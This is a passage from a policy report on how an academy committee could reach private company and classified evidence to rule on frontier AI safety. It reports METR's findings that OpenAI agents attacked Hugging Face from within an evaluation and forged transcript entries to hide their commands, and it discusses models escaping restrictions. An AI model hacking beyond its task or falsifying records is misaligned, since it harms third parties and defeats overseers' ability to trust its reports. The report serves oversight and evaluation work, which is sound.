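3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the behaviour?

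OpenAI asked for the seventh and also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out three of METR's earlier questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The agreed questions were reasonable for finding out what had happened, but a committee ruling on whether the model was safe would have needed answers to most of the excluded ones.

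The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and asked for more. OpenAI added about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

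On the second visit, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were a poor guide to the agents' other activity.

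OpenAI invited the team back again for 15 and 16 August and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. A simple search had picked out every agent that had used the main message board. In a new test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts, the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and believed the writers of another six were also in the set. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

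The extra evidence changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had faked some entries in their own transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. They found at least 96 cases, all small-scale experiments that were easy to spot, but could not rule out better forgeries. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and did not suggest that the company had withheld transcripts on purpose. But if the team had stopped after the two days it had planned, it would have missed most of the agents' activity and been unable to say how much it had missed.

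The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not test what it would do under other conditions. They also saw only one transcript for the period from 26 June to 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's statement that no critical steps were missing.

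The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that ran the remaining 5% or so of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. An academy committee would face the same problem, and the company might object if the committee gave secret transcripts to a rival's model instead. The agreement would have to settle which AI tools the committee could use.

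### How access shaped the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could remove any non-public information from their report. When it did, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

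Some of the removals were substantial. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let the public version quote only 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the research model, which a committee judging whether a model had unintended aims would particularly want. OpenAI cited intellectual property in each case.

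Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The investigators were conscious of this, and it affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their substantive claims.

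METR was honest to publish that footnote, but readers cannot tell which judgement calls it refers to. An academy committee would feel the pressure less because it disbands when its study ends, but the academy itself would still want companies to cooperate with the next study. A developer allowed to comment on tone would also have more influence over the text than the Academies allow a sponsor.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

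In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI offered outsiders longer and deeper access. Both said they would welcome third-party evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

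The evaluators replied with a list of conditions in an open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by October, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to be independent, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. They want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ. They also want evaluators to be free to describe their methods, findings and access, to speak directly to the company's board, and to publish their evidence after a redaction process with a time limit and a short list of permitted grounds. Evaluators should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, and should have the same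 access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The companies were less generous in negotiations than in the September statements. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

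Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, so the account may describe an opening position.

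Promises of editorial independence do not settle the argument, because the information a company values most can also show how risky its model is, as with the training methods that OpenAI removed from METR's report. An evaluator who can write any conclusion but cannot publish the reason for it has only part of the independence that the letter demands.

The evaluators have also faced questions about their own independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. Some evaluators also have people in common, such as a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Because of these connections, hiring several evaluators may bring less variety of view than a committee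 expects, though the connections do not show that any finding is wrong. An academy should ask evaluators about their funding and past employers, as it would ask its own members.

### What evaluators had obtained by November

OpenAI published the first detailed terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the work as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September. The Accord calls for independent evaluation but, as Reuters noted, does not specify how it should work.

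Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception and manipulation among the behaviours those tests should catch. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

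UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes some of the terms of Apollo's access to OpenAI. OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and results, and will let the team query versions of models saved during training. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. It will also choose which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

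The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's publication terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer check. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

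Apollo's terms improve on those of the July investigation by limiting the grounds for withholding information. But they are awkward for an academy, because a committee judging a developer's plan would rely heavily on interviews with staff. The company could keep an engineer's account out of the report by declining to attest to it, and the committee could reveal only that the company had declined.

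thezvi welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall well short of the access equal to employees' that Altman had pledged on 12 September. Assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, they can speak to only some of the staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first project is also narrower than the one it proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's July investigation, argued that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well, though they left it on bad terms. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and Transluce's follow-up in early 2027, with broader access, would be an early test of that.

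Anthropic's plans were less advanced when Reuters reported on them in October. The company had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### Who signs, and what to settle first

The academy should sign the confidentiality agreement with the company, and each member should sign a short undertaking to the academy. If members signed directly with the company, each would face the legal risk alone. The academy is also better placed to resist a bad clause. It should refuse any term that stops members from examining a rival's models, because a committee could not compare developers under such a term. Some of the restrictions Reuters described would have this effect.

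The agreement also has to cover the academy's staff, outside reviewers and review monitors, who cannot judge the findings without seeing at least some of the evidence. A company will want to know who these people are. The academy could let it object to someone who works for a competitor, but a general right of approval would let the company help choose the people who judge it. Such a right would also make it hard to keep the reviewers' names from the committee until publication.

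The committee needs to get the other terms in writing before it sees any of the company's material, because the company has little reason to agree to them once the committee has spent months on the work.

| Term | What to agree | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The committee's questions, with a right to add more if the evidence raises them | METR agreed seven, none of them on how the behaviour arose in training |
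| Further requests | A deadline for each reply, and a written reason for each refusal | METR received near-complete transcripts only on its third visit |
| Completeness | A random sample that the committee draws from the company's own records | Tracing 100 messages revealed that most of the activity was missing |
| Interviews | Private conversations with staff the committee chooses, and protection for those who speak | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo Research can speak to |
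| Publication | The committee decides its findings, and the company checks only for its own secrets | Reuters saw a contract that can bar publication of confidential information without consent |
| Redaction | A closed list of grounds, a time limit and a right to describe what is missing | OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report |
| Disputes | A person outside both organisations, named in advance, who decides within a set number of days | The AI Evaluator Forum asks for direct access to company boards |

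The last row matters because a company's board could overrule an obstructive manager but would still have a duty to the company. A retired judge with technical advisers could decide whether a passage really reveals a trade secret, and both sides would have reason to be moderate if they knew someone else might read the disputed text. If a company rejected any outside arbiter, the committee should at least keep the right to publish a list of the requests the company has not answered.

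The committee also needs a right to keep its own working notes. During the July investigation, METR's team wrote part of its first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI then sent the document to the investigators' outside accounts. That worked because the company was cooperating. If there had been a dispute on the last day, the team might have had to negotiate to get its own draft back.

### What the law can compel

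The European Commission has the strongest legal power to examine frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. To do this, it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

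The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out such an evaluation, and members of a European academy could well qualify. But they would be answering the Commission's questions, and the Act's confidentiality rules would make it hard for them to reuse the evidence in an academy study. An academy could have more influence by taking its concerns to the Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts can alert the Commission to a systemic risk and so prompt an evaluation. These powers concern models that developers place on the European market, so they probably would not extend to a plan for a model that nobody has trained.

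American state laws offer an academy much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines these narrowly, centring on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack started inside an evaluation, so the law did not require a report. The law also exempts incident reports from California's public records rules, so an academy could not get them through a records request. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports and gives outside scientists no right of entry.

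Pressure to go further is growing. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws called recent reports of agents hacking companies a warning shot. California has also sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence to the other side, as one did with Toyota's code. An academy could use whatever the court made public, but it could not choose what evidence to seek, and courts often keep trade secrets under seal.

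At the federal level, the proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes closest to what a committee would need. It would have outside experts evaluate whether an AI company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An article in Fortune (2026) that supports the bill argues that it would create a market for independent verification and so attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. An academy that relies on volunteers would be poorly suited to that market, since the work would presumably have to be repeated as companies changed their models. The academy would gain more from a clause giving it access to the verifiers' full reports. Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals in late November, so a study starting now cannot count on them.

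Congress could also use the law that commissions the study to require companies to supply evidence. It has given investigative powers to temporary bodies before, such as the commission on the September 11 attacks, which could issue subpoenas. If a government department held the power to demand documents for the committee, the law would have to make the department pass on every request unchanged. Otherwise, the arrangement could breach Section 15's ban on government control.

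## Getting access to classified evidence

A company can decide to open its files to an academy, but a committee can see classified evidence only if the government that controls it agrees. In the United States, the government has to approve the institution, then each person, then each person's access to particular material. The National Academies have a security office that handles this process, and its guidance to members describes the obligations they would take on.

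### From the contract to the reading room

The process starts with a government contract or agreement that requires access to classified information. Under the federal security rules for contractors, published on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, neither an organisation nor its employees may see such information until a government security agency has judged the organisation eligible. The organisation cannot apply for this itself, so a government agency or an organisation that is already eligible must sponsor it, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

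Permission to store classified material is a separate decision with strict standards. Where a contractor relies on alarms, the rules on eCFR require the staff who monitor them to hold Secret clearances and work under the constant supervision of a US citizen who is also eligible for Secret material. An organisation that can't meet the storage rules may still be able to send its people to read documents at the agency.

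The National Academies already have designated secure rooms and a classified computer system, so one of their committees could probably go straight to getting its members vetted. A university or a newly created commission might first have to become eligible to handle classified material.

Each member who needs a clearance fills in a long government questionnaire on topics such as past addresses, foreign contacts, finances and drug use, and investigators check the answers. After members receive a clearance, automated checks can search criminal, terrorism and financial databases at any time, and members must update the questionnaire every five years, according to *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the National Academies' security office.

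According to the same guide, a member's clearance lasts only while an active government contract requires classified access. It lapses when the work under the contract finishes or the member leaves the project, and the sponsoring agency can suspend or revoke it earlier.

A committee member with a security clearance must still show a need to know what is in a particular document, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) explains. In practice, the holder of the document decides whether the member has shown this need, so an agency can withhold part of a file even from a committee whose members are all cleared.

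To read a document at an agency, a member first asks the Academies' security office to send proof of clearance. The security officer for the project must confirm that the visit relates to the contract. If the material is sensitive compartmented information, the category that protects most intelligence sources and methods, the government sponsor must also approve the visit.

By default, the National Academies forbid members from taking even unclassified notes in classified sessions, because a member might write down something secret without realising it. They have made exceptions in a few cases where the sponsoring agency explicitly agreed. Members may discuss what they read only in designated rooms with the doors closed, and the Academies' guidance rules out hallways, bathrooms, cafeterias and cars.

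All this would slow down an assessment of frontier AI. METR's investigators at OpenAI had so many transcripts that they used AI agents to analyse them. A committee working on a classified computer system could use only the tools approved for that system, and its members could not pass the reading to their students. Even for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, the Academies do not let assistants use members' logins.

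### Time, and who is left out

Security clearances can take longer than a study's schedule allows. In 2004 Congress told agencies to aim to decide 90% of applications within an average of 60 days. Top-secret cases have often taken much longer, and in late 2024 the agency that vets most applicants was averaging about eight months for new ones. Waiting times may have changed since then, but a committee should plan for a wait of months. Most members cannot apply until the Academies have chosen them and the contract is in place, so a study could be a year old before all its members can read classified evidence.

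Frontier models can change faster than academy members can get security clearances. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, mentions a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. By early September, OpenAI had submitted the model's successor, Astra, for government review. A member who applied for a top-secret clearance during the GPT-5.6 rollout could easily still have been waiting when Astra went on sale.

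Appointing people who already hold clearances would save time, but most of them work for the government, its contractors or its laboratories, so a committee of them would have trouble persuading people that it was independent of the agencies. They are also more likely to know computer security than the study of whether models pursue unintended aims, since much of that work happens in companies, universities and small non-profits. An academy could instead seek clearances for only a few members, but the others would then have to decide how far to rely on their colleagues' accounts of evidence they had not seen.

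Many more experts are ineligible for a clearance because they are not US citizens. An agency can occasionally grant a foreign expert a limited authorisation, but it does not cover top-secret material. Geoffrey Hinton, who is British and Canadian, could therefore sit on an Academies committee but could not read its most sensitive evidence. An academy in another country would depend on its own government to obtain the American material and share it.

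Some people who are eligible for a clearance will decline it. The National Academies' *SEAD-3 Reporting Program* lists what cleared members must report to the security office, including foreign travel, changes in personal status and certain kinds of adverse information. The security office also encourages members to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, which may make it harder for a committee to argue freely. Everyone who receives a clearance signs a lifelong secrecy agreement.

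A clearance can limit what a member can say. If a newspaper published a leaked government assessment of a model, a cleared member who knew that the information was classified could not cite it in public, though anyone else could discuss it. The Academies' guidance is to answer "No comment" and report the matter to the security office. A specialist who writes about AI for a living might reasonably prefer to stay uncleared.

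### Dependence on the agency

The agency that holds the evidence may also sponsor the contract, judge each member's need to know, approve visits and decide whether anyone can take notes. It can also suspend a member's clearance. The study may suffer even if every official acts in good faith, because an official who knows little about AI may not see why the committee needs the transcripts behind a test score.

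An agency that selected all the evidence would be close to breaching Section 15's ban on government control, but a committee cannot force it to release more. What the committee can do is settle some terms before the contract is signed:

- The contract should run for some months after publication. Otherwise the clearances will lapse as the report comes out, and members will be unable to return to the evidence when critics challenge them.
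- The agency should agree that the number and dates of the committee's requests, and of any refusals, are unclassified.
- Members should be able to take unclassified notes under an agreed procedure, since the Academies allow this only with the sponsor's explicit permission.
- Where possible, another agency should pay for the study. The agency with the evidence would still judge need to know, but it would have less influence over the committee's budget and schedule.

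Academy committees have planned to review classified material before. CPS-VO's *National Research Council Study of Cybersecurity Science* describes a study that would review classified and unclassified research programmes, then issue an unclassified report with a classified annex if necessary. That committee was asked to recommend a direction for research, but a committee judging whether a model is safe would depend much more on individual test results.

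### The classified tests under Executive Order 14409

The US government is supposed to have one body of classified evidence on frontier AI, because a published order required it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model".

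The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the director's work.

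The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", a group that the government helps to choose and that gets the model early. News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

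Under the order, the departments are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". An academy committee could argue that its members are researchers and that a safety study is an appropriate reason to share. But under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so the committee would depend on officials' goodwill.

Because developers take part in government testing voluntarily, the government may lack results for the model the committee is studying. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Before anyone fills in a security clearance questionnaire, the committee should ask which models the government has tested.

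### The framework the government kept back

The departments finished the framework by the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. A few days later, officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish the framework, Semafor reported. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

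Outsiders know some of the framework's outline. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not release their code. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of the covered models as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available today. Neither source explains how officials test the models or what they do with a bad result.

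As of September, neither the administration nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even say whether a company had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but his statement does not show whether Astra crossed the threshold or what the testers found.

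In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury to enforce the request. Later that month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

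The government's first response to the lawsuit was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, reproduced rows of the greyed-out pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He found little in them beyond the names of two officials in the correspondence, one of whom was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

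Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record, and on 30 October the government refused all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and the index attached to it. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it links to the letter, which Protect Democracy has posted. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

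| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

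The internal-advice exemption covers presidential communications, deliberation among officials and legal advice. The government said it had drawn the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, so the same records contain both classified and proprietary information.

When the government invoked the national security exemption for the framework, it was claiming that at least part of the document was now secret, although the order had not classified it. If that claim stands, an academy committee would probably need cleared members just to read the seven pages of terms under which a developer had submitted its model. The index contains nothing about test results because Protect Democracy had not asked for them.

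The government had released nothing more by early November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing. The lawsuit could still lead to the framework's release, but a committee starting work now should not count on it.

### The case for keeping some of it secret

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A Semafor columnist argued that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it to itself. Governments also have the same safety reasons as companies for withholding dangerous transcripts and test questions.

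The columnist also argued that critics should worry less about official secrecy because officials have little to hide yet. Nobody can truly certify a model as safe, he wrote, and no laboratory, non-profit or agency can settle the fear that people will one day lose control of AI. A committee should take these limits seriously, since they would apply to an academy too.

These arguments justify secrecy about test questions and detailed findings, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding whether a review took place. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. At a minimum, she would publish annual figures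 on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

Under that arrangement, an academy committee could cite the outcome of a review in its ruling without any clearances, and use its cleared members only for the questions the outcome left open. But the trend in 2026 was toward publishing less. De Mooy notes reports that, days after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian body for testing AI, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

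### How much of a ruling the tests could support

Even full access would leave most of a safety ruling unsupported, because the order concerns computer security. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said the order was meant to let companies share "cutting-edge cyber models" and that it was not overseeing all new models. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack.

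Section 2 of this report set out four claims that a ruling might make. The cyber tests would contribute to each of them unequally.

| Claim | What the classified cyber tests could add | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Scores on attacks too sensitive to publish, from questions the model is unlikely to have trained on | Help with biological or chemical weapons, and other abilities outside computing |
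| Its safeguards hold | An idea of the damage that someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed | How often the safeguards fail, and whether a thief could copy the weights |
| It does not pursue aims its makers did not intend | Whether the model could break out of a restricted environment if it tried | Whether it would try, and whether anyone would notice |
| The next model will also be safe | The pace at which cyber ability grew across the models tested | Whether the developer would stop after a bad result |

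The third row matters most for a ruling on superintelligence. People could lose control of a system if it were able to escape their restrictions and had some tendency to do so. A very low score on the cyber tests would be reassuring, because a model that cannot break into other computers has fewer ways of escaping. If the score is high, the risk depends on the model's behaviour, which a test of ability does not measure.

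The leading models are unlikely to score low, since OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face. A secret score might show how much further such agents could go. It would be harder for the committee to determine why the agents did it and whether OpenAI's changes would stop them doing it again. The evidence on those questions is mainly in the company's training records.

The administration has left that side of safety largely to the companies. Under the voluntary White House Accord, they agreed that by the end of 2026 they would announce a process for internal controls to monitor their models' alignment and hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors' reports could be more useful to an academy than the NSA's scores. They would be company secrets, not classified, so a committee could negotiate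 for them without clearances.

Other classified work may be more relevant to control. Three days after the order, Trump issued a presidential memorandum directing national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", the Congressional Research Service reports. The memorandum also provides for joint testing with companies. If the agencies have tested whether military or intelligence systems stay under their operators' control, the results would bear on the third claim. The committee would have to ask, possibly at several agencies, since the memorandum involves the Departments of Defense and Energy as well as the intelligence agencies.

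Government files may contain company secrets too. The Congressional Research Service expects developers who join the framework may face closer questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). A committee that found such answers in an agency's files would probably need permission from both the agency and the company to use them. Asking the company first would usually be quicker.

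### Intelligence on foreign AI programmes

The US intelligence agencies publish some of their views on foreign AI. In their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment for 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A committee could freely cite this judgement about China's ambitions, but could not learn from it how close a particular Chinese laboratory was to matching an American model, or whether the laboratory had stolen an American company's weights.

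The fourth claim may depend on those details, because a developer that believes a rival is about to overtake it may not keep to its plan. The committee would want to know whether the government's evidence supported that belief, because developers have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Agencies may have the same interest, especially when an assessment of a foreign programme might help justify their budgets.

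Companies cannot supply this evidence, and nobody can obtain it by testing a model. Clearances would therefore be more useful here than for the cyber scores, where the public already has a fair idea of what the leading models can do. The material would also be among the hardest to reach, because much of it would be sensitive compartmented information. The government would have to approve every visit, and foreign members could not attend.

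## Checking and reviewing evidence behind closed doors

Scientists usually check a published result by trying to repeat it. Nobody outside an academy study can do that with a company's private test records or an intelligence report, so the study's committee and reviewers must check this evidence before publication. How well they can do so depends first on how many of them see it.

### The whole committee or a few members

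If every member can read everything, the committee can argue over secret evidence as it would over a published paper, and each member can judge the whole ruling before signing it. But this rules out foreign experts and anyone who declines a security clearance.

A cleared subgroup that reports to the rest lets the academy keep those experts, but the other members then have to accept an account of evidence they cannot properly question. A specialist in how models conceal their aims might immediately recognize that a classified experiment was badly designed, but without a clearance she would never see the design, and she could not write a useful dissent from a finding that rested on it. The subgroup may also be unable to tell its colleagues why it changed its mind.

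The committee can limit the damage by having all its members draft findings from the open evidence first. The subgroup would then check each finding and report whether the secret evidence supports it, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The other members would have more reason to trust these reports if the subgroup included people who had disagreed in the open discussion. But if the subgroup reported a contradiction, the others would still have to choose between their own reasoning and their colleagues' word.

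The committee does not face this choice with company secrets, because members only have to sign a confidentiality undertaking to read them. A developer may still ask that fewer members read its material, but the committee should agree only for a few especially sensitive items, such as the details of an unreleased training method.

### The test-ban study

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) is a useful precedent for a fully briefed committee. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The Obama administration wanted the Senate to reconsider, and in 2009 the White House requested the study to learn whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them and whether it could detect other countries' secret tests. The committee had to judge a future risk from partly secret evidence, as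 a committee ruling on superintelligence would.

The nine members included a former head of the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command. According to the National Research Council's published biographies, seven had served in the nuclear forces, designed weapons, worked at a national laboratory or led the weapons agency. The other two were university scientists who had advised the government. An AI committee built the same way would consist mostly of people from the leading developers and the intelligence agencies. It would understand the evidence very well, but outsiders would doubt its independence.

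The government gave the committee access to the 2010 National Intelligence Estimate on the treaty, which is the intelligence agencies' joint judgement, and to other intelligence reports. The committee also questioned the people who briefed it. According to the National Research Council's list of meetings, it met 13 times between September 2009 and January 2011. It visited Livermore, where the directors of all three weapons laboratories briefed it, and the Air Force centre that monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Intelligence officials briefed it in Washington. After a meeting in March 2010, the members refined their text in secure teleconferences.

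A separate subcommittee of five seismologists wrote material for the main committee, raised its own issues and helped fit its work into the report. This arrangement was nearly the reverse of a cleared subgroup, since the main committee held the intelligence and the specialists supplied expertise. The committee did not say whether the seismologists also saw the intelligence. In an AI study, uncleared specialists could similarly write advice on how to test for hidden aims, which cleared members would then apply to the secret results.

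The committee prepared classified and unclassified versions of its report. It stated that the findings and recommendations were identical, except for a few in which the public version paraphrased a classified passage. The National Research Council's published summary gives figures for the international monitoring network, whose performance is public. For example, the network could detect explosions "well below" one kiloton anywhere in the world if nobody tried to muffle them. The summary describes monitoring by the largely classified American system as "superior" to the international network's, without indicating by how much.

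The committee also described the weaker but open international network as a common baseline for discussing suspected violations when the United States did not want to share its own data. An AI committee could arrange something similar by running a public test alongside each secret one. Outsiders would learn less about the danger from the public test, but they could repeat it on any model they had access to and check whether the committee had run it competently.

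### A year in security review

The Research Council completed its peer review in March 2011 and gave both versions to the sponsoring agencies for security review. The public version appeared on 30 March 2012. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, put the declassification review at about 11 months in *NAS Report Builds Technical Case for CTBT Approval*. That was more than a third of the two and a half years between the committee's first meeting and publication.

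The committee updated some data in the meantime, but some text and figures were still a year old when readers saw them. The updates also came after peer review. Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough for such a report to remain useful, but a ruling on a particular AI model might be out of date by the time it was published.

Another weakness was that one of the sponsors, the Department of Energy, runs the weapons programme that the committee was assessing. The department therefore helped to decide what the public could read about its own programme. The committee's statement that the two versions had the same findings is reassuring, but only people who could read both could confirm it.

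### What reviewers can see

The Academies choose the reviewers themselves and look for a range of views, according to the National Academy of Engineering. A standing committee of academy members oversees the process. Each reviewer receives the complete draft and the statement of task, and the authors get the comments with the reviewers' names removed. The authors then send a detailed written response to the outside monitors. Under the National Academies' guidelines, reviewers also judge whether the authors have admitted where the evidence is uncertain or incomplete.

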